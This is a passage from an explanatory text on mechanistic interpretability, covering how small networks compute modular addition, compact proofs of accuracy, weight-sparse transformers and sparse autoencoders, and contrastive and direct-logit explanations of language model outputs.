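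Anyone could invent an explanation like this for a network that adds correctly, so the tests matter more than the explanation. Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the weights that encode the inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The formula in step 3, with one fitted strength for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for each pair of question and possible answer.

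They also changed parts of the computation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula using waves of a single frequency. Replacing these neurons with their formulas left accuracy unchanged and raised the network's error by 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five frequencies cut it by 70%. Finally, they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five sums. The error was then 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

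The explanation is still approximate, leaving 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained and 79 neurons without a good formula. But the model improved when everything outside the explanation was deleted, which suggests that the unexplained part was mostly left over from the memorising stage.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect gradual learning that the outputs didn't show. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, accuracy on new questions hardly changed. By measuring how well the five frequencies worked alone, they found that the network was building the circular method throughout this period. Accuracy jumped only later, when training removed the memorised answers, so the learning would have looked sudden to anyone who watched only the outputs.

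### A different algorithm for the same table

Similar networks don't always learn this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. The networks with ordinary attention learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which the paper calls the Clock. In other networks, the researchers fixed the attention weights so that each position always received the same share, and these learned a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

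Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds their angles. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies between the centre and 4, as does the midpoint of 2 and 6. All pairs that add up to 8 have midpoints on the line through 4 and 10. A network can therefore find the sum by determining which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily.

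The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock face. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. No line through the centre can separate them. In general, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

| method | score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a+b−c)) |
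| Pizza | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| · cos(w(a+b−c)) |

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 3 and 5, 0.5 for 2 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They removed all but one circle from a network with fixed attention. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle, 91.4% with three, and all of them with three more. The circles fail on different pairs, so combining them reduces mistakes. A network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to answer every question correctly.

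Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. As the strength of attention increased, the learned method changed fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks changed at a higher strength. Some networks may use both methods, on different circles.

A perfect Clock network and a perfect Pizza network choose the same answer to each of the 3,481 questions. A complete table of questions and chosen answers therefore can't determine the internal computation, just as the lender's decisions couldn't show whether the weight on income was 2 or 3. The networks' full lists of scores do differ, because only the Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Richer outputs can thus reveal some of the internal computation, although a person needs a good idea of what to look for.

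Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Other networks placed the numbers along a line or on a twisted three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the methods those networks use for future study.

### Whether these are really two algorithms

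McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

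The theorem can't apply directly to 113, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. The networks use approximate groups instead. On the circle with frequency 14, neighbouring points differ by 8, so the answer 17 is grouped with 1, 9, 25 and 33. A neuron using this frequency is active on one stretch of the circle, which narrows the answer to a group like this one. On the circle with frequency 35, the neighbours of 17 are 59 and 88. Each additional frequency rules out more wrong answers, until only 17 fits them all.

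McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the neurons follow simple waves, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a one-half probability of putting every wrong answer at least 10% below the right one. They trained networks with one to four layers on many moduli and found this slow growth in all three types of network (Clock, Pizza and networks without attention). Nearly all first-layer neurons followed simple waves in all three types. Deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated formulas.

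Whether there is one algorithm or two then depends on how detailed the description is. The shared procedure is enough to explain why such networks can add, but predicting which questions a damaged network will get wrong also requires knowing whether it uses midpoints.

McCracken and colleagues' account of earlier research also shows how easily people can misread even small networks. One team proposed a general method for this family of tasks and reported finding it in networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Another team analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method, based on exact groups. McCracken and colleagues agree with the second team and conjecture that approximate groups will be found across the whole family, but they haven't tested the cases in between.

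When trained on modular addition, a network with one layer of neurons and a fixed code for each number learns every available frequency, which would be 56 for the modulus 113. If it has another layer, or can learn its own code for the numbers, it uses only a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this change but don't know why it happens or how many neurons each frequency requires.

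### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Explanations like "it adds angles" are hard to grade. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, in which an explanation is good if it helps to prove, with little computation, that the network is accurate. Someone who doesn't understand the network can still prove this by running it on every input, but someone who understands its internal computation should be able to skip most of that work.

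Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neuron layer, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all worked in the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 21 and 20, the head gives them weights in a ratio of about 77 to 23, so the network returns 21.

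A proof in their sense is a program that reads a network's weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach, along with a mathematical argument that the guarantee is valid. They measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions, including these:

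| what the proof does | operations | guaranteed accuracy | unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| separates the network's paths and checks fewer cases | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| also uses the explanation of how the head works | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| the same, with a cruder treatment of worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to know exactly what the network does, assuming the structure described in the proof is correct.

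The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that, in these networks, a head that correctly handles certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also correctly handle mixtures of those inputs. The third proof takes one-sixteenth as much work as the second but guarantees only 70%. The cruder version guarantees only half as much because it adds together worst cases that can't occur at the same time.

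The third proof guaranteed a lower accuracy for the same networks because "attends to larger numbers and copies them" only approximates what their weights do. The table of attention strengths is almost a pure ranking by size, with a main component some 600 times as strong as the next, but it has small irregularities. When Gross and colleagues compared different networks under proofs of the same type, those closer to a pure ranking tended to get better guarantees. This suggests that the method rewards explanations for matching the network, as well as for being short.

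*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations of neural networks, treats the two quantities as measures of accuracy and simplicity that trade off against each other. A better explanation should improve one without worsening the other.

Small errors may be a serious obstacle to using the method on larger networks. The attention table is a product of several sets of weights, each with its own irregularities. In the actual network, these irregularities mostly don't add up. But a short proof that simplifies each set separately has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a network that is easy to describe roughly could still have no short proof of its accuracy.

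The method also measures the work a computer must do, and the third proof still takes about two million operations, too many for a person to follow. Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. But the proofs do provide a check on explanations that sound complete, because a proof exposes every part of the network that an explanation ignores.

### Whether results on toy models carry over

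These networks are all tiny, and their tasks have exact answers that mathematicians already understood. A large language model does thousands of things at once, and nobody can write down in advance the function it should compute. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Elhage and colleagues note that the neuron layers they left out hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Many attention heads also interact with those layers, so studying attention alone can explain less than a third of the parameters.

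Some findings from small models recur in large ones. Elhage and colleagues report that large models also contain many induction heads, built in the same basic way as in two-layer models, using a head that attends to the previous token. Researchers would have had a harder time recognising them without first studying two-layer models. But this is evidence about one mechanism, and it leaves most of a large model unexplained.

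The circular method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, which had learned modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. It also represented its inputs as waves and combined them with the trigonometric identities. The method may work for other operations too. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that multiplication modulo 113 has the same kind of circular structure if zero is excluded. These tasks are all still toy arithmetic.

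Another reply to the objection is that even toy models are hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a set of challenges for anyone who hopes to understand neural networks completely. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC sets a demanding standard for full understanding, and doesn't think the field is close to meeting it for these models. It argues that understanding models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

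The addition network has about 160 times as many parameters as the largest model in ARC's collection, yet a page of trigonometry explains nearly everything it does. So the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. A network is much easier to understand if its task has a neat mathematical structure that the researchers already know, and even simple tasks may lack one. In 2026, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks for the public to reverse engineer, included one that only had to count the different symbols in a list of ten.

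## Language models trained or redescribed to compute sparsely

A network that only adds numbers can use all its neurons for that task, but a language model has to handle poetry, tax law and Python with the same neurons. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so each neuron carries parts of several concepts.

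Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own combination of activations:

| concept | neuron 1 | neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| poetry | 1 | 0 |
| sport | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| cookery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer detects whether a text is about poetry by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in the poetry row and adding the results. A text about poetry gives 1. A text about sport gives −0.5, which a standard neuron turns into 0, so the layer doesn't wrongly detect poetry. A text about both poetry and sport gives 0.5 for each topic. A text about all three topics gives 0 for every topic, the same as a text about none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if few of the concepts occur together. It also makes neurons hard to interpret, because a negative value in neuron 1 could mean sport or cookery.

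Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested the idea that networks combine concepts by addition. They added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result, but adding pixels instead of activations did not work. These results support the idea, though a network with a separate neuron for every concept would pass the same test.

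### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent superposition during training by allowing the network only a few connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so this limit favors representing each concept in one place.

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code. Most of the models had eight layers, and the vector at each position in the text held 2,048 numbers, called channels, which every layer reads from and writes to. In an ordinary transformer of this size, each neuron has a weight for every one of those channels. Gao and colleagues changed the training as follows:

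1. The program updates all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each set of weights, it keeps only the largest, whether positive or negative, and changes the rest to zero.
3. It repeats this at every update. During the first half of training, it gradually reduces how many weights it keeps.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight that the program has set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The program also limits how many activations are nonzero, but much less strictly, allowing about one in four.

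The models have one dense part, a table with a score for every pair of successive tokens. A transformer with no layers consists entirely of such a table, so the table is easy to understand. Because of the table, the network doesn't have to use its few connections to memorise which tokens commonly follow which.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse network does many things, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to study separately. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to tell whether a variable holds a string or a set.

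For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could do the task. A part is, for example, a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads, and each connection is a single nonzero weight. The program gave every part an on/off switch and searched for the fewest parts that kept the prediction error down to 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It fixed each switched-off part at its average activation over the training data, so the part carried no information about the text.

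Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks even with the rest of the network disabled. Disabling only a task's circuit made the network much worse at that task.

### Closing quotation marks and counting brackets

The researchers then worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these examples are probably easier to read than most. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections, and it works like this:

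1. One neuron in the first layer is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double quotation mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string attends to the position where the first neuron was active, which is the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position. A positive value raises the score of a double quotation mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

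A person can follow this on paper for a string of any length. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Some of its parts have the same meaning throughout the code in the training data, but others also respond to unrelated things.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the resulting signal over all the tokens so far. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

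Gao and colleagues realised that the model should make mistakes because it takes an average over tokens instead of counting brackets. Suppose it predicts two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15, and one when it is below. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. The same two among forty tokens give 0.05, so it should wrongly predict one. The full network, with nothing switched off, did make this mistake on long nested lists. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment above a simple list could also make it close the list with two brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

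The researchers used the explanation to predict errors on kinds of input that they had not used to find the circuit, and these errors were not apparent from the model's good performance on short lists. This is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit. However, the channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

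The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that assigned its value, and a later head finds that token by matching the name. Induction heads work much the same way. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly understood.

### What sparse training costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions, because those weights can go in more places. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also found that training on more text improves a model's predictions but generally makes its circuits larger.

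The main obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both for training and for use. Sparse models are inefficient on graphics chips, which get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, because scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. The researchers think that even specially designed chips could not fully close the gap between sparse and dense models, and they consider it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model with this method.

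### Whether the circuit is what the model really uses

A small circuit may do a task without showing how the full model does it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. In the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was not as large.

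But the search also found circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one nonsense task, a sentence about a man had to continue with "is", and one about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 parts got this right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts.

Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him" because the first person is a man. Every example in the search had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and many of the resulting circuits got nearly all the same-gender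 sentences wrong.

Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. One commenter suggests that when a program can remove many parts, it can find a combination whose effects happen to cancel out. Drori also set removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits, and later thought averages might have given more accurate ones. Gao and colleagues say their own circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which the activations of removed parts come from other texts. The bracket result is less open to this criticism, because they checked its predictions on the full network.

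### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers find circuits only for tasks that they think of testing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked whether a single weight has a consistent role across all the text a model handles. For each weight, their program does the following:

1. It sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where this changes the model's predictions most.
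2. It gives these places to a language model, which writes about 100 short conditions that might describe them, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. It runs the original model with the weight switched on only where the condition is true, then only where it is false.

The score for a condition depends on how much of the weight's effect it accounts for:

recovery = (E_off − E_cond) / (E_off − E_on)

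Here E_on is the model's average prediction error with the weight, E_off is the error without it, and E_cond is the error with the weight switched on only where the condition is true. To pass, a condition must have a recovery of at least 75%, and its opposite must have at most 25%. The condition must also be false for at least half of the tokens, because otherwise "any token" would pass for every weight. For one weight, the "import" or "from" condition had a recovery of 100%, and its opposite had 0%.

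The program then tests the best condition on ten new samples of text. The "robust" column counts only weights whose average score on these samples is reliably high enough:

| model | same text | one new text | robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

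All the percentages are for nonzero weights. In the last row, a language model given 100 attempts per weight found conditions that seemed to fit 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, but almost none of these held up on new samples. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The robust rate is about six times as high in the sparse one. The percentages depend on which language model writes the conditions, but the order of the four models stays the same.

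Individual weights can be more specific than the neurons they feed. In the model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron responds to numbers. The program found a separate condition for each of that neuron's nine incoming weights, including conditions for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some of them may have a clear role that the method can't express, because its conditions in practice depend on only a few neighbouring tokens and so don't capture roles such as "inside an open string" or "refers to a person". Other weights have effects too small to measure well. Even among weights with large effects, only about a quarter have a reliable description. Nobody knows how many of the rest have one complicated role and how many have several. The reliable descriptions also specify only when a weight matters,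 not what it does.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights need no explanation, so the vast majority of the weights in a sparse model are explained. Counting the zero weights makes the result sound better than it is, because only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's computation, and those are the ones a reader needs to understand. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, then out of every 1,000 weights, 990 need no explanation and one or two of the other ten have a description. The explained share is then above 99%, but it would be 99% even if none of those ten had a description.

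### Redescribing a finished model

Because sparse training is so expensive, many researchers look for a sparse description of a model that already exists. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then uses the list to rebuild the activations. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |f_i|

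where x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f_i are the numbers in the list, called features. The penalty is the same as the lasso's, but it applies to activations instead of weights. For the two neurons that hold three concepts, an ideal list would have one feature each for poetry, sport and cookery. A text about sport would then have one nonzero feature instead of two neurons that each mean several things. For a large language model, the list can have millions of features.

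There is some evidence that people find sparse vectors easier to read. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment on the vectors that represent words. People saw several words whose vectors had high values in the same position, plus one word that didn't belong, and had to identify it. They were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with a sparse version.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network's concepts are rarely active and combine by addition. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons of ordinary language models are already as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder provides, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. This suggests that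 researchers may be able to do without sparse autoencoders and may have given up on single neurons too soon, although a neuron that is rarely active can still have several meanings.

Knowing what a model's features mean doesn't explain how the model uses them. According to Gao and colleagues, one attempt to build circuits from sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces a model's neuron layers with sparse features and draws a graph of how the features affect one another for a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues say it works on commercial models for a variety of behaviours, but it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections that apply to every prompt are also noisy, so researchers have to draw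 a new graph for each prompt.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two models with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded whether a quotation mark was single or double. They changed the recorded type from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

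Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for a sparse description of the weights themselves. They replace a table of weights, W, with the product of two tables, A and B, that are mostly zeros. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with three inputs and three outputs, for example, uses six numbers to stand in for nine weights. Their program looks for the tables that minimise

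the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero numbers in A and B together

where h is the activations that the model feeds into W. An exact solution is NP-hard to find, so the program settles for a good one by adjusting A and B in turn.

Yan and colleagues report that this method copies the original model as accurately as the main alternatives with less than 1% as much data, and produces circuits with fewer connections. They tested it on a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its tables. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, they replaced all 48 tables in the attention and neuron layers, then retrained the nonzero numbers. A circuit with fewer connections takes less time to read, but someone still has to work out what its units mean.

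### Few parts in total or few active at once

A model can be sparse because it has few connections in total or because few of its parts are active at once. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, from the team behind the weight-sparse models, distinguishes these ideas. In a sparse autoencoder, each feature is active only occasionally, but every feature could still be connected to every other. In a weight-sparse model, most possible connections don't exist for any input.

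The two kinds help with different tasks, as with the decision tree that has a billion nodes but decides any case in at most 29 questions. If a sparse autoencoder has a million features and a hundred are active for a given text, a person can examine those hundred to understand what the model did with that text. To understand the whole model, they would need to know all million features and how they connect, and two layers with a million features each have a trillion possible connections between them.

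Making fewer parts active at once can mean having more parts in total. Suppose a network that drives a car stores the car's speed and direction as two numbers, both always in use. A sparse autoencoder might turn these into dozens of features, such as "fast and heading north", with only one active at a time. Each feature would be easy to name, but the original two numbers would be more useful for understanding how the network steers.

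Some large language models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their weights for each token. Gao and colleagues don't call these models weight-sparse, because almost all of their weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues' own circuits apply to every example of a task, according to a short post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, so a reader doesn't need a new diagram for each text.

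Counting only the nonzero weights makes these models look slightly simpler than they are, because a full description must also include the positions of those weights. If a network doubles in size but keeps the same number of nonzero weights, each of them could be in twice as many places, which adds about one bit per nonzero weight to the description. This is a small increase if the larger size lets the network represent its concepts separately.

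### Whether a large model can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this whole line of research rests on the flawed assumption that a large model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They also point out that Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

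The size of the models makes the objection plausible. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, about 90,000 times as much as the text of a 300-page book. Language models also store many separate facts, such as people's birthdays, that can't be worked out from a general rule.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect at least some compression. A network that does well on new data must have learned patterns, and a pattern can be described more briefly than all the cases that follow it. But a short description isn't always understandable. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but harder to read. A model could also use concepts that people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the view that people can understand most of what matters in such models "Explanatory Optimism". They say the field depends on this view, but they present it as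 a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

Another possible reply is that explanations don't have to be short, which fits Olah's comparison between networks and operating systems. Part of the objection remains, since no single person would understand the entire model, but a team could still understand any part it needed to.

The length of an explanation also depends on how exact it must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". One sentence can explain how the sparse model closes a string, but it won't give the exact probability of every next token. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but a guarantee requires much more detail.

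Gao and colleagues share some of the doubts. They expect that circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large, so people might need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Among other things, they suggest explaining less of the model by training a bridged sparse model only on texts that involve an important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request.

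The objection seems strong against explaining a whole model, since most weights are unexplained even in networks trained to be readable. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. The sparse model uses nine connections to close strings, however complicated the rest of it is, and the bracket circuit revealed an error that dense models also make. But researchers chose those tasks because they were simple, and nobody has yet shown that a behaviour like deception has a circuit that a person could understand.

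## Outputs, and models that feed their outputs back in as inputs

Each of the sparse code models' tasks had only two possible continuations, which leaves out much of what makes a language model's output hard to explain. The lender's model returns a single score, or a yes or no once the lender applies the cutoff, so a reader only has to ask what pushes the score up or down. A classifier with k classes computes k scores, and somebody could ask why one class scored higher than another for any of k(k − 1)/2 pairs. There are 45 pairs for the ten handwritten digits and about 1.25 billion for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which computes a new set of scores for every token it writes.

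### Asking about two candidates

Choosing a single token also involves several decisions at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The next word has to be a verb, end in "-ing" and describe something a dog does. Standard methods for scoring the influence of each input word often pick out "from". That explains the "-ing" ending but not why the model chose "barking", since "crying" and "walking" would also fit after "from".

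Their remedy is to ask why the model preferred "barking" to one particular alternative. One way to find out is to blank out an input word and see how the gap between the two scores changes. With invented scores:

| input | "barking" | "crying" | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| full sentence | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| without "from" | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| without "dog" | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

"From" matters most to the score for "barking" alone, because removing it lowers that score by 5 points, while removing "dog" lowers it by only 1.5. But "from" contributes nothing to the difference, and "dog" contributes 1.7. Yin and Neubig found that in GPT-2 itself, "dog" pushed the model towards "barking" rather than "crying", while "stop" pushed it towards "barking" rather than "walking".

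The difference between two scores also has a simple meaning. A language model turns its scores z into probabilities with the formula

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, so ln(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b. A difference of 2 makes "barking" about 7.4 times as probable as "crying", whatever the scores of the other 49,998 tokens.

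People also explain things this way. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives the example of a reading comprehension question about how a family will travel. To explain why the answer is "by train" and not "on foot", a person might point to the line about meeting the family at the station.

The measured benefit of these explanations to people is small. Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely, and collected 4,000 guesses. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with one standard explanation method, and 65.6% with the contrastive version of that method. On the half of the sentences where GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, their accuracy was at most about 52%, with or without an explanation, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

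Nobody has to answer all 1.25 billion questions separately, because many are versions of the same one. Yin and Neubig compared common words with 10,000 alternatives each and grouped the alternatives that GPT-2 ruled out using similar evidence. When the word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns, so the comparisons in that group were all about gender.

### Splitting a score into contributions

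Researchers can also trace the same difference to parts of the network, because each attention head and neuron layer adds something to the vector at the last position. A token's score is the product of that vector with the token's own list of weights, u. Since the vector is a sum, so is the score:

score = u · (v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …) = u · v₀ + u · v₁ + u · v₂ + …

Here v₀ is the vector that the network starts with at that position and each later v is what one part adds. Researchers call this direct logit attribution ("logit" is the usual name for a score before it becomes a probability). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) extends it to the difference between two tokens, which only requires subtracting one token's weights from the other's. The gap of 2 between "barking" and "crying" might split like this:

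| part of the network | contribution to the difference |
|---|---|
| starting vector | 0.1 |
| head that attends to "dog" | 1.6 |
| another head | −0.3 |
| neuron layer | 0.6 |
| total | 2.0 |

Each head's contribution can be split further by source token, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. Of the 1.6, perhaps 1.5 comes from "dog" and 0.1 from everything else. However, the network rescales the last vector before computing the scores, and the scaling depends on all the parts together, so the sum is exact only if we hold the scaling fixed.

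The method takes little compute and often gives a readable answer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a network that places digits in a grid with rows, columns and boxes. Some heads each handle one kind of region. If a digit is already in a column, the head for that column lowers the digit's score in all the column's cells. The researchers also replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured how the scores of illegal moves changed.

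They needed that extra test because direct logit attribution counts only what a part adds directly to the final scores, and misses its effects through other parts. The induction head that continues "Then Mrs" with "Tandry" depends on an earlier head, which records that "Mrs" came before "Tandry". Suppose the induction head directly adds 4 to the score of "Tandry" and the earlier head adds 0. Disabling the earlier head would still remove those 4 points, because the induction head would no longer find a match.

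This happened in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), which studies a network that continues sequences of vectors generated by a fixed rule. One layer's heads wrote almost entirely in directions that don't directly affect the final scores, so their direct effects were hard to see. The next layer's heads seemed to push away from the right answer, and the paper suggests that they correct an earlier overestimate. A reader who took their negative contributions at face value would think those heads were harmful. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) uses the method only to find heads worth studying and leaves the question of cause to later ablations.

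*DePass* (2025) splits the vectors at the start into one component for each input token and carries the split through every layer. The components still add up to the final score, and they also include influence that passes through other parts of the model. But neurons are not additive, so any such method depends on a chosen rule for dividing the effect of each interaction among the inputs involved, as SHAP does.

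### One answer, many passes

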